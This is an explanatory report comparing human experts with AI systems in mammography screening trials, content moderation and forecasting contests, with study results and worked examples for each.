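| AI clears low scores | No radiologist | Two radiologists, with AI support | Two radiologists, with AI support |
| Decision referral | No radiologist | Radiologist without AI | AI flags the exam as suspicious |

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million exams. Designs that sort exams by AI score found as many cancers as conventional reading, with 11% fewer recalls and 44–70% fewer initial readings. But they counted only two prospective studies among the 13, and the others mostly simulated the AI's role on old records.

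### Decision referral: who is better at which scores

The clearest evidence on where radiologists outperform the AI comes from one of these simulations. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) developed an AI on mammograms from the German national programme. They tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites whose images had not been used to develop it. Using a separate set of exams, they set a lower cut-off that 97% of cancers scored above and an upper cut-off that 98% of normal exams scored below. The AI classified the exams that scored outside these cut-offs, and a single radiologist's original verdict was used for those in between.

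The last two rows of the table show what happens if the lower cut-off moves and the upper one stays put.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly clears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Combination, 97% of cancers above lower cut-off | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Combination, 95% above | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
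| Combination, 99% above | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

The AI alone has lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist, but the combination outperforms both of them on both measures. The AI alone uses a single cut-off, and its sensitivity and specificity imply that this lies between the combination's two cut-offs. The AI therefore gives the same verdicts on the lowest and highest scores in both setups, and their results differ only because of the middle band. Having a radiologist decide those cases instead of the AI finds 5.2 more of every 100 cancers and avoids 3.0 false alarms per 100 healthy women. On the lowest and highest scores, the AI does better than the radiologist, finding 2.6 more of every 100 cancers and raising about one fewer false alarm per 100 healthy women.

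The middle band holds a little over a third of the exams, and widening it brings diminishing returns. Suppose 10,000 women attend and 60 have cancer. Moving the lower cut-off from the 95% to the 97% setting gives the radiologist about 1,080 more exams to read, which detects 0.9 more cancers and causes about 90 more false alarms. Moving it to 99% adds another 1,850 exams, which detects 0.7 more cancers and causes about 100 more false alarms.

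Every cancer in these data had been detected at screening, either by at least one of the two original readers or at the meeting that followed, so the AI could not get credit for finding a tumour that everyone had missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident verdicts, right or wrong, and would read the remaining exams just as they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with withheld scores casts doubt on the second assumption. Vara, the company that sells the AI, funded the study.

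### Learning the cut-offs from past cases

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses past AI scores and clinicians' decisions to learn when to defer to a clinician. In outline, such a method takes past cases that record the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and whether the patient had the disease, and groups them by score. It counts the errors that the AI and the clinicians made in each group, and assigns the group to whichever side's errors did less harm. For a new patient, the score alone then determines whether the AI or a clinician decides.

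In an invented example, the AI missed 4 cancers and raised 90 false alarms among 1,000 past exams with middling scores, while radiologists missed 2 and raised 60. Radiologists did better on both counts, so they should read the exams in this group. Among 6,000 exams with low scores, the AI cleared everyone and missed 2 cancers, while radiologists missed 1 but recalled 100 healthy women. Someone has to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth 100 needless recalls and the time to read 6,000 exams, because the answer can't be determined from the data.

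A score band is a cruder version of Alur and colleagues' groups of patients whom no available algorithm can tell apart, and it requires only the AI's output. The approach can also be used outside breast screening. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes CoDoC as a way of using confidence scores to combine the strengths of AI and radiologists, and tests its own decision system for staging liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the advanced stage, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. The system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

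Routing can also depend on the radiologist's uncertainty instead of the AI's. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, had four radiologists with two to five years' experience in mammography read from a set of 600 exams, 120 of them with cancer. When a radiologist was unsure, the final result was the more suspicious of the radiologist's and the AI's assessments. This raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. It saves no reading time, though, because a radiologist still has to read every exam. The test also left out exams that experts had first rated "probably benign", which are presumably among the most uncertain.

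### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested how radiologists behave once they know the AI's score, which simulations can't show. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to determine which group's exams to read. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. They could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images.

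By design, at least one radiologist read every exam in MASAI. The trial therefore tested removing the second radiologist for most women, and it provides no direct evidence about screening without any radiologist.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a 29% higher detection rate. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 against 109,692), and the number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 against 765).

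Radiologists were still needed for the exams that the AI scored highest in MASAI. The AI marked 655 exams as extra-high risk, and the instructions were to recall all of these women except where the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the other 400 or so would have increased the group's 1,110 recalls by more than a third. At least 317 of the 655 women, and very probably more, had no cancer that screening detected, because screening detected only 338 cancers in the whole group. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the AI alone decided the exams in its top band.

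*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly did so, but it did not show a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

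The gain in sensitivity may come partly from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), so most of the additional cancers would apparently not have surfaced within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, but finding harmless ones also raises sensitivity as the trial measures it. Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

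### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use the AI

The German PRAIM study tested decision referral in everyday practice, using a later version of Vara's AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious exams as normal, 59% of those in the AI group. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% normal, a "safety net" warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it. All other exams came without an AI verdict.

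Radiologists still read every exam, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI software. The statistically adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same.

The adjustment matters because women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, and some used it for exams it had already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This left the AI group with fewer suspicious exams. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gap of about 8%, so more than half of the reported increase depends on the correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and it held up, but a randomised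 trial would not have needed it. More than half of the additional cancers were *in situ*, which means they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of those never do. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The study's detailed counts show how unevenly the radiologists' time paid off.

| Exams in the AI group | Number | Average reading time | Cancers found |
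|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 39 seconds | 20 |
| All others | 105,848 | 67 seconds | 1,659 |

If both readers took the average time, radiologists spent about 170 hours on normal-tagged exams for every cancer they found there, compared with less than two and a half hours per cancer on the other exams. They also recalled 1,885 women with normal-tagged exams who turned out not to have cancer, or 94 for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these exams, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

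The safety net was a much better use of radiologists' attention. It issued 2,233 warnings, and radiologists changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls, of which 204, more than one in three, found a cancer. Longer follow-up is needed to learn how many cancers are among the 1,156 exams on which radiologists rejected the warning.

### The Córdoba trial: leaving low scores unread

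Elías-Cabot and colleagues came closest to removing the radiologist altogether, in a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that each of 31,301 women had her exam assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read every exam without AI under the standard strategy. Under the AI strategy, Transpara cleared the exams it scored from 1 to 7 by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its support.

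Radiologists did not read 19,917 of the exams under the AI strategy, but two radiologists read those same exams under the standard strategy, so every woman had a human reading. Radiologists did 63.6% fewer readings under the AI strategy than under the standard one (22,768 versus 62,602). The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase well above the trial's limit of 5%.

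Because both strategies covered the same women, the cancers can be sorted into a two-by-two table by whether each strategy found them, but the number that both missed is unknown.

| | AI strategy found it | AI strategy missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard strategy found it** | 174 | 24 |
| **Standard strategy missed it** | 54 | unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, 11 were in exams that the AI had cleared. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists had read with AI support, so leaving low-scoring exams unread accounts for less than half of the AI strategy's misses. The 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were all in exams that radiologists read. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it, but the equivalent comparison is 24 to 54.

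ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the 11 cancers, or 10 of them, had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A single radiologist picked at random would therefore have found about 6 of the 11 after reading 19,917 exams, or roughly one cancer for every 3,300 exams read.

The trial also suggests that radiologists may still be needed for one type of exam, which a hospital can identify in advance. Nine of the 11 cancers that the AI wrongly cleared were in exams made by *tomosynthesis*, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin layers. The AI reduced readings by 65.5% for tomosynthesis and, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by 62.1% for ordinary mammograms. These figures imply that the AI wrongly cleared about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams, compared with one per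 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms.

Eleven cancers are weak evidence for a rule, but an earlier Swedish simulation, included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, gives a similar figure. In that simulation, the same version of Transpara cleared tomosynthesis exams with scores of 3 or below, about half of the total. Detection fell from 8.6 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000, or about one missed cancer per 1,200 unread exams. Until a newer version does better, low-scoring tomosynthesis exams need a radiologist more than low-scoring mammograms do.

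Detection rose by 29% in MASAI, 18% in PRAIM and 15% in Córdoba, but these figures can't be used to rank the designs because the studies used different software, rules for readers and populations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pools MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the result because the studies addressed different questions. Transpara's maker states that neither the software's American clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a radiologist.

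### Whether radiologists catch what the AI misses

The two standard readers in Córdoba didn't know that the AI had given an exam a low score. In practice a radiologist would often know, and might look less carefully. PRAIM allows a rough test of this, because the software also computed tags for the control group, whose exams radiologists read in their ordinary programs. Among exams tagged normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 control exams (23 per 100,000) and 20 in 154,891 exams in the AI group (13 per 100,000).

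The tag doesn't seem to have made radiologists careless. They read normal-tagged exams quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for exams without an AI verdict, but they sent them to a consensus meeting about as often as the control group did (5.2% and 5.1%). The gap may also be due to chance or a difference between the groups, since there were only 45 cancers in total and no random assignment. If the tag did cause the whole gap, radiologists found about 16 fewer cancers because of it, compared with the 204 they found because of the safety net.

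People also miss many of the cancers that an AI misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one commercial AI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The upgrade mostly improved the AI on tumours that radiologists were already finding.

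Radiologists would have trouble filling the remaining gap. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 Swiss women who had an interval cancer after screening. Radiologists who reviewed the women's screening mammograms saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%). Reviewing old images is easier than screening, where nearly every exam is normal, so 31% is probably an upper limit on the share of these cancers that more careful reading could have caught.

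Counting cancers that are diagnosed later also changes the comparison between AI and radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). It detected a quarter of the interval cancers. Leibig and colleagues had found their AI less sensitive than radiologists, but their data contained only cancers that radiologists had found. When Google's system then ran at 12 sites without influencing care, the exams differed enough from the earlier ones that its cut-offs had to be reset. A hospital therefore can't simply adopt the score bands from a published study.

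A programme can't use a cancer's type, grade or hormone receptors to decide which mammograms need a second reader, because these are known only after a biopsy. In MASAI, the AI group had fewer detected lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 against 40). The difference could be chance, although Hernström and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a smaller Spanish study. AI-supported reading was not weaker at finding small or slow-growing tumours. Most of the additional invasive cancers in MASAI measured 20 millimetres or less, and the lowest grade showed the largest increase.

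MASAI's final results do not seem to show a weakness in detecting in-situ cancer, although sensitivity for it did not improve. Screening detected 68 in-situ cancers in the AI group, about 50% more than the 45 in the control group. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from all interval cancers leaves 7 in the AI group and 4 in the control group that were not invasive. Sensitivity was therefore about 91% and 92%, which left little room for improvement.

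Breast density, by contrast, is visible on the mammogram before diagnosis. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, which is a reason to consider extra human reading, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts in MASAI, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI support and 60% with two radiologists alone. Even with AI, screening missed nearly three in ten of these women's cancers, and a different scan, such as ultrasound or MRI, may help them more than having another radiologist read the same mammogram.

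## Content moderation: context, language and contested rules

*Content moderation* is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing, labelling or hiding them. Moderators have no equivalent of the biopsy that can settle whether a radiologist or an AI read a mammogram correctly. The usual way to check a decision that a post was hateful, rather than merely rude, is to ask another person, and moderators often disagree.

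### How a post reaches a human moderator

On a typical large platform, an AI scores each new post for how harmful it is likely to be. The platform removes posts above an upper threshold, leaves up posts below a lower one, and queues the rest for human reviewers. Users can appeal afterwards, and another person may review the appeal. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in spring 2023, or four million monthly posts per reviewer.

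Platforms are also giving more of their content review to AI. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of Meta's content review in June 2026. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing a Financial Times report, says that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

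The two thresholds resemble the score bands in breast screening, but a platform gets less feedback than a hospital. A cancer that screening misses usually turns up later, whereas a harmful post that the AI leaves up may never be noticed unless a user reports it. The platform learns the right answer mainly for posts that a person reviews, and the AI's scores select those posts. If the AI is confidently wrong about some kind of post, nobody reviews such posts and the AI never gets the labels that would correct it.

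### Choosing posts for review when the reviews also train the AI

Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm that deals with this selective feedback and with delays in the human queue. In their model, the AI knows only a post's type *k*, for instance that it contains a certain word. Each post has a cost *c* for every period it stays up, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if users benefit from it. A reviewer can see *c*, but the AI can't. If nobody reviews a post, the expected loss per period is

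*r*ₖ = min( E[max(*c*, 0)], E[max(−*c*, 0)] )

The first term is the expected harm from leaving the post up, and the second is the expected benefit lost by removing it. Without a review, the AI's best choice is the action with the smaller expected loss.

An invented example shows why this differs from sending borderline scores to people. Suppose every type A post has a net harm of 0.1. Because that is close to zero, a two-threshold system would send these posts to reviewers, even though the AI can remove them all without loss. Of the type B posts, 80% have a net harm of −2 and 20% have a net harm of 3. Their average is −1, so the system might leave them all up, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per post. Reviewers can prevent that loss, so their time is better spent on type B.

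When the AI knows how costs vary within each type, the algorithm sends a post to the queue if

β *r*ₖ ℓₖ ≥ *Q*ₖ

where ℓₖ is the number of periods for which people will keep seeing the post, *Q*ₖ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and β is a weight. A post therefore needs a stronger case for review when the queue is long. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the type with the most waiting posts, giving preference to types that take less time to review.

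Lykouris and Weng compare the algorithm with an idealised benchmark that has the same limited number of reviewers. They prove that the algorithm's average excess loss grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime, apart from a factor that depends on the number of post types. If the AI decides everything alone, or people review everything, the excess loss can grow in proportion to the lifetime, so making posts last four times as long could quadruple the loss instead of at most doubling it.

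A platform that doesn't know the costs has to learn them from reviews. A common approach is to assume optimistically that reviewing a little-known type of post is as valuable as the data allow. In a simulation with 100,000 periods, Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. Posts of one type were harmful half the time and stayed visible ten times as long as posts of the other type, 95% of which were harmful. The long-lived posts always had the longer queue, so reviewers never saw a post of the mostly harmful type and the AI never learned to remove them.

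The proposed remedy is a second queue for posts that are worth reviewing mainly because the AI can learn from the label. If the AI can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, the algorithm moves one post of that type to the front, provided no other such post is waiting. In the same simulation, this method identified the mostly harmful type early. But the model assumes that reviewers are always right and that the costs of each type never change. Once the AI is sure about a type, the second queue stops sampling it, so without some random checks, the system could miss a harmless word turning into an insult.

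### People and models on the same content

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared professional reviewers with AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was to identify videos that advertisers don't want next to their ads, which is known as *brand safety*. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. In the table, *recall* is the share of risky videos found, *precision* is the share of flagged videos that were risky, and F1 is an average of the two that falls sharply if either is low.

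| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 97% | 98% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% | 87% | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | 0.87 | $419 |

Human reviewers outperform Gemini 2.0 Flash almost entirely because they wrongly flag fewer safe videos. At these rates, the AI would miss about 20 of the 823 risky videos and wrongly flag about 150 of the 677 safe ones. Reviewers would miss about 25 and wrongly flag about 15. If people checked only the roughly 960 videos that the AI flagged, the whole job would cost about $680 instead of $974. The saving would be much larger on ordinary traffic, where few videos are risky. This arrangement would work badly with GPT-4o, which found only 64% of the videos about death, injury and conflict, because nobody would look at the ones it missed.

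The models' mistakes included classifying a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" as drug content. But the comparison favours the reviewers, because Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, and a senior member of the reviewers' team graded a sample of their work. The models are also several generations old.

Meta reports the opposite result for newer systems. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) states that in early tests these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe the start of the systems' deployment. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, by November Meta was claiming that they made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.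 These statements include no sample sizes and don't identify who decided what counted as a mistake. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the improvement must be far smaller in some categories than in adult solicitation, and people may still be better in a few.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which uses AI to label nudity, gore and self-harm, and people to label rudeness, intolerance and threats. The researchers judged that 27 of 1,000 randomly drawn posts broke Bluesky's rules. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, while Bluesky's system found about 3 and wrongly flagged none. This is weak evidence about human judgment, because Bluesky's moderators presumably never saw most of the posts that its system missed. Running Gemini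 cost about one cent per post, so AI can read every post at a price no human team can match.

Whether people outperform AI also depends on the rule being enforced. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven models on English text posts from Bluesky. The models caught 95–98% of the posts that Bluesky's moderators and two researchers all agreed were rude. For intolerance and threats, the models cleared 98–100% of harmless posts but missed more violations, and the lowest catch rate was 72%. A threat that the AI misses gets a low score and never enters the human review queue, so user reports may be a better way to find these posts than the AI's score.

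Models also err in different directions. On the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content, whereas the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes learning to predict a model's errors and weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review.

### Hate speech: poor verdicts, useful rankings

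The largest test, reported in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on 21 September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet, and 0.29% were hateful. Hate this rare is difficult to remove automatically. Even a classifier that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 2% of the rest would be right about just 12% of its flags. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones, and older specialised classifiers did no better at any threshold. The most common false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group.

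The specialised classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets they scored highest. A person reading those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend that AI sort the tweets and people decide. In their simulation, the moderators whom Twitter reported employing would have prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hate. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The study uses the annotators' verdicts as the reference answers, so it can't show that a hurried moderator would decide better than GPT-5.1.

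### The kinds of post that people are said to understand better

People who defend human moderation usually point to posts whose meaning depends on language or context. The evidence that current models lag is strongest for *less-resourced languages*, those with little text for training. Tonneau and colleagues found that models performed particularly poorly in non-European languages, and Levi and colleagues' models did worse on videos that weren't in English. Meta's newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but employees told the Guardian that the systems still struggle with nuance outside English. A platform can therefore use a post's language to decide whether to send it to a human, if it hires people who speak that language. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, preventing most of the exposure to hate took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as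 many for Arabic.

*Counter-speech* often quotes hateful language to condemn it. Tonneau and colleagues found that the specialised classifiers mistook some tweets that quoted or mentioned hate for hate itself. They do not report this specifically for GPT-5.1, so how far the newest models share the problem is uncertain. People also make this mistake. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, considered a post of an Indigenous artwork whose title quoted a slogan of forced assimilation to condemn it. An automated system had flagged the post, and two human reviewers in turn had judged it to be hate speech.

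For coded or newly coined language, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a language model can only apply past usage, because that is what it learned from. This is a good reason to expect a delay in recognizing new meanings, but the delay may be short. Chou and colleagues describe an earlier system, HateGuard, which used GPT-4 with step-by-step prompts and reached F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.99 on new forms of hate speech on Twitter. Meta also reports that its newer systems adapt to changing code words and emoji. People may therefore be most useful for noticing that a word has a new meaning, after which a model can find the posts that use it that way.

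The meaning of satire and reclaimed slurs depends on who is speaking and to whom. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. A filter removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because it contained a word on a list of racist terms, although the writer was using it about themselves. A human moderator can see the joke, but a better AI might too. On cases where people had overruled such bots, the best language model in the study did almost as well as on undisputed human decisions (F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.61). Errors by keyword filters are therefore poor evidence that satire or reclaimed slurs need a human moderator today. The headline comparisons with human moderators don't score satire or reclaimed slurs separately, so they don't show whether the newest models still lag behind people on either.

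The same is true of images whose meaning depends on a caption. Older systems often judged text and images separately, but the models Majumdar and colleagues tested read them together. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the violations in a set of 1,000 posts that resembled known violations but that Bluesky had left unlabelled. Many of those posts contained images, so the result shows competence with mixed posts in general. It does not isolate posts in which neither the words nor the picture is objectionable alone. Another Oversight Board case from 2021 concerned a captioned meme about Turkey's denial of the Armenian genocide. Two human moderators thought it broke the rules, though they disagreed about which one, and the Board restored it as satire.

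Models also do worse than human moderators when the evidence lies outside the post. Among Reddit comments for which moderators had given a reason, trolling made up about 10% of the disputed ones but only 5% of the undisputed ones. A moderator may need the rest of the conversation or the user's history to recognise trolling. Alipour and colleagues gave the models only the comment, the community's description and its rules, and Majumdar and colleagues had their models judge each Bluesky post without the surrounding thread. Humans would probably lose some of their advantage on such posts if platforms gave the AI the same context.

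### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed through the platforms' own procedures. This figure covers only appealed decisions, so it is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

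The share of appealed removals that a platform reverses depends on who appeals, as well as on how often the platform errs. Suppose it removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and that 10% of the wronged users appeal but only 1% of the others do. It then receives 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 34% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all its removals were wrong. If a simpler form led 20% of the wronged users to appeal, while the others still appealed at 1%, the reversal rate would rise to 51% without any change in the quality of moderation. A reversal may also reflect new information or a more lenient second reader, and the overall rate doesn't separate decisions by AI from decisions by people.

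Appeals against removals also leave out harmful posts that stayed up. The EU's public database of moderation decisions omits them too, because platforms file an entry only when they restrict something. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes another source, the reports that platforms must publish in a common format at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest platforms.

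Independent dispute bodies cover both kinds of error. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), users can dispute a platform's decision to leave a post up as well as a decision to remove one. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026), but these too come from people who chose to complain.

To estimate an error rate, someone has to judge a sample of all decisions again. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They drew equal numbers from nine categories, so the figure doesn't describe Bluesky's usual mix of posts. Using it to estimate Bluesky's error rate also means assuming the researchers were right whenever they disagreed with Bluesky.

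### When moderators disagree with each other

Chou and colleagues measured how often different judges agreed on whether a post was rude. Bluesky's moderators and the two researchers agreed with one another on 83–92% of posts, and the AI models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84–91%. By this measure, replacing a human moderator with a model changes about as many verdicts as replacing one human with another. When the reference answer is a human verdict, humans can outperform AI only by agreeing with other humans more often than the AI does, and they didn't do so for rudeness.

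People agree much less on difficult posts. Majumdar and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 across all their labels. It fell to 0.27 when two of the researchers looked at posts that two models had labelled differently and judged which model had decided better. The researchers usually agreed when the choice was between "sexual" and "porn" for adult content, but only 40% of the time when it was whether a post was rude or acceptable. Sending such a post to one moderator therefore hardly makes the answer more reliable. Tonneau and colleagues suggest several independent reviews together with clearer guidelines.

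Alipour and colleagues studied disagreement among moderators using 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, many of them political, ending in November 2022. About one case in seven was disputed. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. The best language model scored 0.51 on cases where human moderators had disagreed with each other, about what guessing would achieve, and 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. This doesn't show that people are more accurate on the disputed cases, because when one moderator removes a comment and another restores it, a moderator picked at random from the two matches the final decision only half the time.

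In 11,587 pairs of conflicting decisions in the logs, the moderator who overruled a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But they count the last decision as the right one, so the same pattern would appear if senior moderators simply had more authority.

There is a good argument that human agreement is more than a scoring convention. People write a community's rules to govern how they treat each other, so what its members find insulting is part of what makes a comment insulting. An AI that disagreed with all of them would be wrong, much as it would be wrong if it disagreed with a user about which of two replies that user prefers. But this authority belongs to the community, so a contractor who has never taken part in it doesn't have it either. Local standards also differ. Alipour and colleagues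 estimate that on typical disputed cases the chance of the model matching a moderator ranged from about 46% to 60% between communities.

A community can exercise this authority without reading every post. Majumdar and colleagues found that giving models Bluesky's detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. For Gemini 3.5, examples of past decisions worked about as well as the written rules (F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.60) but cost nearly three times as much. Members could therefore write the rules and decide a sample of hard cases, and the AI could apply their decisions to the rest. Members would have to keep deciding new cases as language and local standards change.

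## Forecasting: which questions human forecasters still answer better

A forecast eventually gets a reference answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas two moderators may never agree on whether a post was hateful. Forecasters also state probabilities, which can be averaged, unlike decisions to "remove" or "keep" a post. Averaging can therefore let a person improve the final forecast even if they are no better than the AI on any recognisable kind of question.

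### The Brier score and a fair contest

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On a single question, someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Unlike the score that Gao and colleagues used for X-rays, the Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

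Comparing two Brier scores is fair only if both sides answered the same questions on the same date, because some questions are much easier than others and news keeps arriving. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared market prices ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The older prices scored 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767, a bigger gap than the current one between the best AI and the best people on such questions.

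The AI must also have no access to the outcome. Developers like to test on past questions because the results are immediate, but a model may have learned the answer in training, or its web search may return an article written after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system as statistically indistinguishable from top human forecasters, but it was tested on questions that had already resolved. A cleaner test uses questions that are still unresolved when the AI answers, although the results take longer.

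### The state of the contest in late 2026

The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a group of people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments and named them *superforecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, compares them with AI on ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting websites ("market questions"). Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics ("dataset questions").
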